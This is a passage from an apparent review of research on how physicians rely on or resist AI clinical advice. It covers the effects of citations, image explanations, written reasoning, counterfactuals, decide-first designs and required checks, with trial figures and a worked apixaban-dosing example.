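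Some evidence suggests that citations can raise trust regardless of their content. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts reported more trust in LLM answers with citations than in answers without them, even when the citations were random. But the participants were only reporting trust, not making medical decisions. The physicians using CORA were more discriminating. They resisted 92% of wrong answers when they had looked at the citations and found no support, though the study required them to look, which a clinic might not.

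### An experiment to settle the cause

To find out what citations do, researchers would have to decide both whether the advice is right and what kind of citation accompanies it. Chanda and colleagues propose combining right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, merely matches the topic, contradicts them, or is absent. For the 79-year-old on apixaban, whose correct dose is 5 mg, the eight combinations could look like this:

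| Citation | Right advice: 5 mg | Wrong advice: 2.5 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | The label's two-of-three rule | A fictitious label that halves the dose for any one criterion |
| Merely related | ARISTOTLE's comparison with warfarin | ARISTOTLE's comparison with warfarin |
| Contradicting | The fictitious label | The label's two-of-three rule |
| Absent | No source | No source |

For each case, the researchers would randomly assign each physician a combination. They would have to tell the physicians afterwards which sources were fictitious.

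The most important comparison is between wrong advice with a citation that is related but doesn't support it and wrong advice with no citation. If physicians reject the wrong advice less often when it has the citation, the citation is doing harm. Contradicting citations would show whether physicians read the sources, because anyone who reads the real label carefully should reject 2.5 mg. Comparing right advice with and without a supporting citation would show how much good citations help.

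The experiment would need many more decisions than the CORA study provided. Suppose physicians resist 65% of wrong advice without citations, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 170 decisions for each type of citation, or 680 for all four. A decision counts only if the physician's initial answer was right and the advice was wrong. If each physician answers 16 questions, half the advice is wrong and physicians alone are right 70% of the time, each contributes between five and six such decisions on average. The study would need about 120 physicians, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

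When an experiment gives wrong advice half the time, physicians may become suspicious and resist the advice more than they would at work. CORA was wrong in only one decision in eight, but at that rate the same experiment would need nearly 500 physicians.

The researchers should also ask only some of the physicians to rate the citations before deciding. Asking whether a passage supports the answer prompts people to read it, and ordinary software doesn't include that question.

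## Trials that showed clinicians reasons, or made them decide first

Software can also show why it gave its advice, by marking part of a scan, listing the variables that mattered most or writing out an argument. If the reason is plainly bad, a clinician might reject the advice even when unsure of the right answer. Researchers have tested these explanations mostly on diagnoses from images. Other researchers have changed the timing of the advice, usually by asking clinicians to decide before they see it.

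### A deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations could protect clinicians from a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

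Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

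| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The trial's registered hypothesis, as copied in Veeva's *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*, was that explanations would partly restore the accuracy lost to the biased models. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have lost about four points of accuracy.

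The explanations did show signs of the bias. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who recognized this could have ignored the prediction. Perhaps few did because highlighting shows which region of an image influenced the model, but not which feature in that region. If the color covers a rib, the clinician can't tell whether the model responded to the bone or to the lung behind it.

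The biased models did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good. On these averages, showing predictions alone would have no net benefit if one case in five had a biased prediction. With explanations, the figure would be about one in three. The comparison between these two figures is rough because the trial did not establish that explanations made any difference with the biased models.

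The clinicians judged different cases with and without AI, so the trial doesn't show how often a clinician abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's advice. It directly compares explained and unexplained advice from both a good model and a bad one, which many later studies don't do.

### Boxes, typical images and heatmaps

A 2024 experiment with 220 US physicians compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. One group saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the AI's advice. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own. Each physician read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice.

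| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19 to 20 seconds |
| Typical image | 85.3% | 26.1% | 23 to 24 seconds |

Physicians who saw boxes clearly did better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they did slightly worse, but that difference could easily be chance, and both groups did badly. Physicians who saw boxes also moved to the AI's answer more quickly, whether or not it was correct. The researchers call this "reliance without verification". Such reliance would raise accuracy when the advice was right even if the boxes didn't help physicians judge it.

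The software's stated confidence varied at random between 65% and 94%. With correct advice, radiologists did better with boxes than with typical images only when that confidence was low, while the other physicians did so only when it was high. This is hard to interpret because the research team also drew more precise boxes for the high-confidence advice. Radiologists made all the explanations by hand to imitate a very good system, so boxes from real software may be less useful. No group saw the advice without an explanation.

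The evidence for annotations looks better in a study of brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations, in three separate sessions. Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

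*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports figures from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 non-radiologist physicians and trainees, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 49% to 128%). With such advice, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time.

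But the 84% includes the benefit of the prediction itself, and it leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. It doesn't show how much the annotations added or whether they helped anyone catch a mistake.

The title's claim about under-reliance also depends on how often the AI is right. With 50 scans, a reader gets correct advice on 40 and wrong advice on ten. If she rejects eight of the 40 and follows five of the ten, under-reliance causes more errors than over-reliance, even though she follows half of the wrong advice. Hospitals with accurate software have good reason to worry about doctors ignoring it, but the error totals don't show that doctors can recognize the software's mistakes.

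Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that annotations significantly improved the performance of non-radiologists in an earlier chest X-ray study led by Gaube. Radiologists gained little. The study tested annotations only on correct advice.

Heatmaps have added little for specialists elsewhere. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

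### When clinicians react differently

An average can hide that an explanation helps one person and misleads another. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of the model's training images, much as a sonographer might recognize a 30-week fetus because it resembles others she has seen.

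| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Appropriate reliance | Not applicable | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The only statistically significant effect of adding explanations was a tiny change in confidence. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimates, whether or not they saw explanations.

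Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a participant relied on the model when its estimate was better than hers, or did not rely on it when it was worse. They also measured the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves toward the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220 and she settles on 213, she has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 when sonographers saw the model's estimate alone, and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, again not a significant difference.

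Individual results varied widely around these averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two others agreed with the model every time in both stages. Some participants' estimates became less accurate with explanations.

Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve. Their age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have chosen the right people in advance. But with only ten participants, the study could have missed all but the strongest predictors. Explanations always came last, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the changes. By the end, participants' average rating of their comfort with using such software in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

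### Lists of influential variables

In the hospitalization study by Bergomi and colleagues, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions on average, although half were wrong. This may be partly because each clinician saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which gave them time to build up trust. The researchers chose this order so that early errors wouldn't put anyone off. However, the clinicians accepted this many despite knowing that some would be wrong.

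SHAP's lists of influential variables were faithful to the model, matching its output in all 50 cases. But a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction only shows which variables produced it. If doctors also use those variables, such as breathing difficulty, the list can look sensible.

Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. They also cite a prescribing study that found no correlation between doctors' ratings of how useful explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. This differs from Nicolson and colleagues' own finding about helpfulness, and is another reason not to judge explanations by ratings alone.

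### Written reasons

An LLM can explain its reasons in ordinary prose, and the format of the explanation seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared how radiologists performed with different formats. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary, step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnostic performance and more appropriate reliance on the LLM. Lists of possible diagnoses, which doctors use routinely, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

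This may be because a radiologist can compare each step with the image, whereas a list of diagnoses gives her little to check. A convincing series of steps could still mislead her.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four explanation formats in a conversational system. They gave 22 general practitioners 40 lung cases each. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read each case before the AI's diagnosis and explanation appeared, and then chose one of three diagnoses. The researchers also varied how often the AI was wrong.

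| Format | Accuracy | Average time per case | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, but a significant difference was unlikely because doctors got only about six to ten of the 220 diagnoses made with each format wrong. Harder cases might have revealed a difference. The study also had no condition without an explanation, and the researchers did not report accuracy separately for cases in which the AI was wrong.

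Trust varied much more than accuracy. Highlighted text had the highest rating and was also the most popular format, chosen by eight of the 22 doctors. Its familiarity may explain both results.

When the AI made more errors, doctors using the decision tree took 107 seconds per case instead of 79, while those using the table took 91 instead of 85. The tree may have helped doctors notice problems and prompted them to check, or it may equally have slowed them down without helping. The accuracy figures are too close to show which explanation is right.

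### Counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the AI's assessment, have produced some of the more encouraging results when the AI is wrong, though in very small samples. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess how well stroke survivors moved. Participants saw either counterfactuals or the features that had most influenced the AI. Both explanations helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants still relied on it too much, but 21% less with counterfactuals than with influential features.

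A larger study in the systematic review of imaging explanations randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual explanations or to one of two other methods. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and those outcomes don't show whether anyone became better at rejecting bad advice.

A counterfactual might have exposed the bias in Jabbour and colleagues' pneumonia model more clearly than a heatmap highlighting bone did. Even a clinician who has never seen a heatmap can easily recognize "Pneumonia would not have been predicted if the patient were 79" as a bad rule. Their trial did not test this, and a counterfactual exposes bias this way only when it is obviously unreasonable. Saying that the apixaban patient's dose would be halved at age 80 sounds just as arbitrary, but it is correct according to the label.

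### Why the results disagree

Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or the communication of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven must have reported both.

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared explained advice with. Three of the studies above measured the benefit of a prediction and the further benefit of explaining it:

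| Study | Improvement from the prediction | Further improvement from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 2.9 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| Neurosurgeons reading MRIs | 5.2 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 7.8 days less error | 1.4 days less error |

In each trial, most of the improvement came from the prediction. Researchers who compare explained AI only with no AI would credit the whole improvement to "explainable AI", although predictions without explanations might have done nearly as well.

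A trial's results also depend on how much of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, included only cases with correct advice and lists this as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that persuades clinicians to agree will raise their accuracy. In the chest X-ray experiment, a quarter of the advice was wrong, and overall accuracy was still higher with boxes than with typical images, at about 75% against 70%. That advantage came entirely from the cases with correct advice.

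Studies that measure trust can't settle the question either, because more trust is desirable when doctors are ignoring good software but dangerous when they are already following bad advice. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a 2024 review, found a positive association between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies.

Expertise explains some of the remaining differences. In Gaube's earlier study, non-radiologists gained more from annotations, probably because they needed more help knowing where to look. They may also be less able to tell when the marked area is unimportant. A study that tested only correct advice would show the benefit of annotations but miss this risk.

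*A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance if they were simpler than the task itself, but not if they were as hard to understand as the task was to do. A radiologist can check a creatinine cutoff against a drug label in seconds, but to check a heatmap she still has to interpret the scan. In the same experiment, rewarding people for correct decisions also reduced over-reliance.

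This would make explanations more promising for the apixaban dose than for a chest X-ray, but most trials have used images. It also can't account for every result. In a study of skin images published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The explanations seem to have worsened clinicians' performance, at least in that setting.

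The evidence therefore supports image explanations fairly well where the main problem is that non-specialists reject correct advice. The best direct test of whether they protect against wrong advice is still the one by Jabbour and colleagues, which found no clear protection. Step-by-step reasons and counterfactuals have had better results against wrong advice, but the evidence for them is more limited.

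### Deciding before seeing the advice

After seeing an AI's diagnosis, a doctor may look for signs that fit it and stop considering alternatives. Asking for her own diagnosis first ensures that she has examined the case. It also records any disagreement with the AI, which she might not notice if she saw its advice first.

The *Nature Medicine* study supports having users decide first, because people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. HospiMedica reports a suggestion that software should have users commit to an initial hypothesis before it shows any output. But more reliance on the AI isn't necessarily worse, and deciding first can also make people ignore good advice.

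*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, and they rated it as less useful. Recording an answer first did not make them slower overall.

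The endoscopists in the Barrett's esophagus study also made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's marking, and they were similarly reluctant to take good advice. That study had no group that saw the marking first, so deciding first may not have caused the reluctance.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many cases there are of each type. Take the earlier clinician with 20 cases in which she was first wrong and the AI right, and ten in which she was first right and the AI wrong. Suppose a new layout makes her more cautious:

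| | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | Right decisions in these 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 19 |
| After | 11 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 19 |

The doctor's accuracy is unchanged, but the software now turns two of her right decisions into wrong ones instead of four. A hospital might prefer that if the software's errors tend to be more dangerous than hers. If the software were more accurate, she would have less wrong advice to resist, and the same caution could lower her accuracy.

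Deciding first also doesn't guarantee independence from the AI. All the physicians in the CORA study recorded an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and many still abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support that advice.

Asking clinicians to record their own answer first makes no sense for some tools. A cardiac arrest alarm, for example, is useful because it alerts staff to a patient they weren't worried about, so they have no first answer to record.

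### Advice on request and required checks

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three software designs meant to make people think about an AI's suggestions. Its 199 participants replaced ingredients in a meal to reduce the carbohydrates. One design showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another asked for a decision first, and the third made people wait for the suggestion. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

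Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that chose software by user satisfaction could reject the version that prevented the most errors. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. The participants were not making medical decisions. Doctors who dislike a required step at work may also find a way around it.

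Showing advice only on request also creates a risk that clinicians will never request it. In the trial of ChatGPT with deliberately flawed suggestions, about 30% of physicians never consulted the tool. That protected them from its errors, but they would also have missed its correct advice. This layout suits doctors who know when they need help, but it doesn't help those who are confident in a wrong answer.

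Requiring a check before people change an answer interrupts them less often, because the check appears only when they disagree with the software and want to switch. The CORA study included a similar step, in which physicians had to rate every citation before giving a final answer. Because every physician did this, the study can't show whether the step helped.

The wording of the check probably matters. If a doctor has entered 2.5 mg of apixaban and is about to change it to 5 mg, "Are you sure?" invites a click. A more useful question would be:

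> You are changing 2.5 mg to 5 mg. Is the patient taking ketoconazole, itraconazole or ritonavir?

This draws attention to a fact that may be missing from the record and would make 5 mg wrong. But if she had entered 5 mg first, her answer would have matched the software's and the question would not have appeared, even if the patient had just started ritonavir. Checks triggered by disagreement can't catch mistakes the doctor and software share, so a check on an unconfirmed fact that would change the dose has to appear even when they agree.

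### Short fields and the time they take

Many clinicians have asked for a short summary with details underneath. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study, radiologists tried simulated tools that described how far a cancer had spread, with explanations at three levels of depth. They said they would be more likely to adopt any of these tools than software with no explanation. They found the deeper explanations more valuable for making decisions but harder to fit into their work, and many thought the effort outweighed the benefit. They wanted to choose the depth themselves.

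These are opinions about simulated tools, so they don't show whether a layered display improves decisions. It has an obvious weakness, since a doctor who already trusts the advice has little reason to open the details. Anything that could make the advice wrong therefore belongs in the part she always sees. For the 79-year-old, the short version might be:

> Apixaban 5 mg twice daily. A small rise in creatinine would halve the dose. Non-prescription drugs not recorded.

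The label's full rule, the trial and the dates of the measurements could go underneath.

Explanations have added little time in experiments. Sonographers averaged 19.6 seconds per image with them and 17.2 seconds without, a difference that could be due to chance. Correct, annotated advice on brain scans saved an estimated 1.8 seconds compared with reading alone, but the confidence interval included zero. Format made a larger difference in the study of conversational AI, where doctors took about 17 seconds longer per case with a flowchart than with a table, which would add nearly 12 minutes a day for someone handling 40 recommendations.

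Physicians read each chest X-ray about four seconds faster when the AI explained its answer with boxes on the image rather than with typical images, apparently because they accepted the answer more readily. Faster reading therefore isn't always an improvement, and a hospital testing a layout should record time separately for right and wrong advice. If doctors spend no longer on wrong advice and rarely open the details, the layout isn't prompting them to check it.
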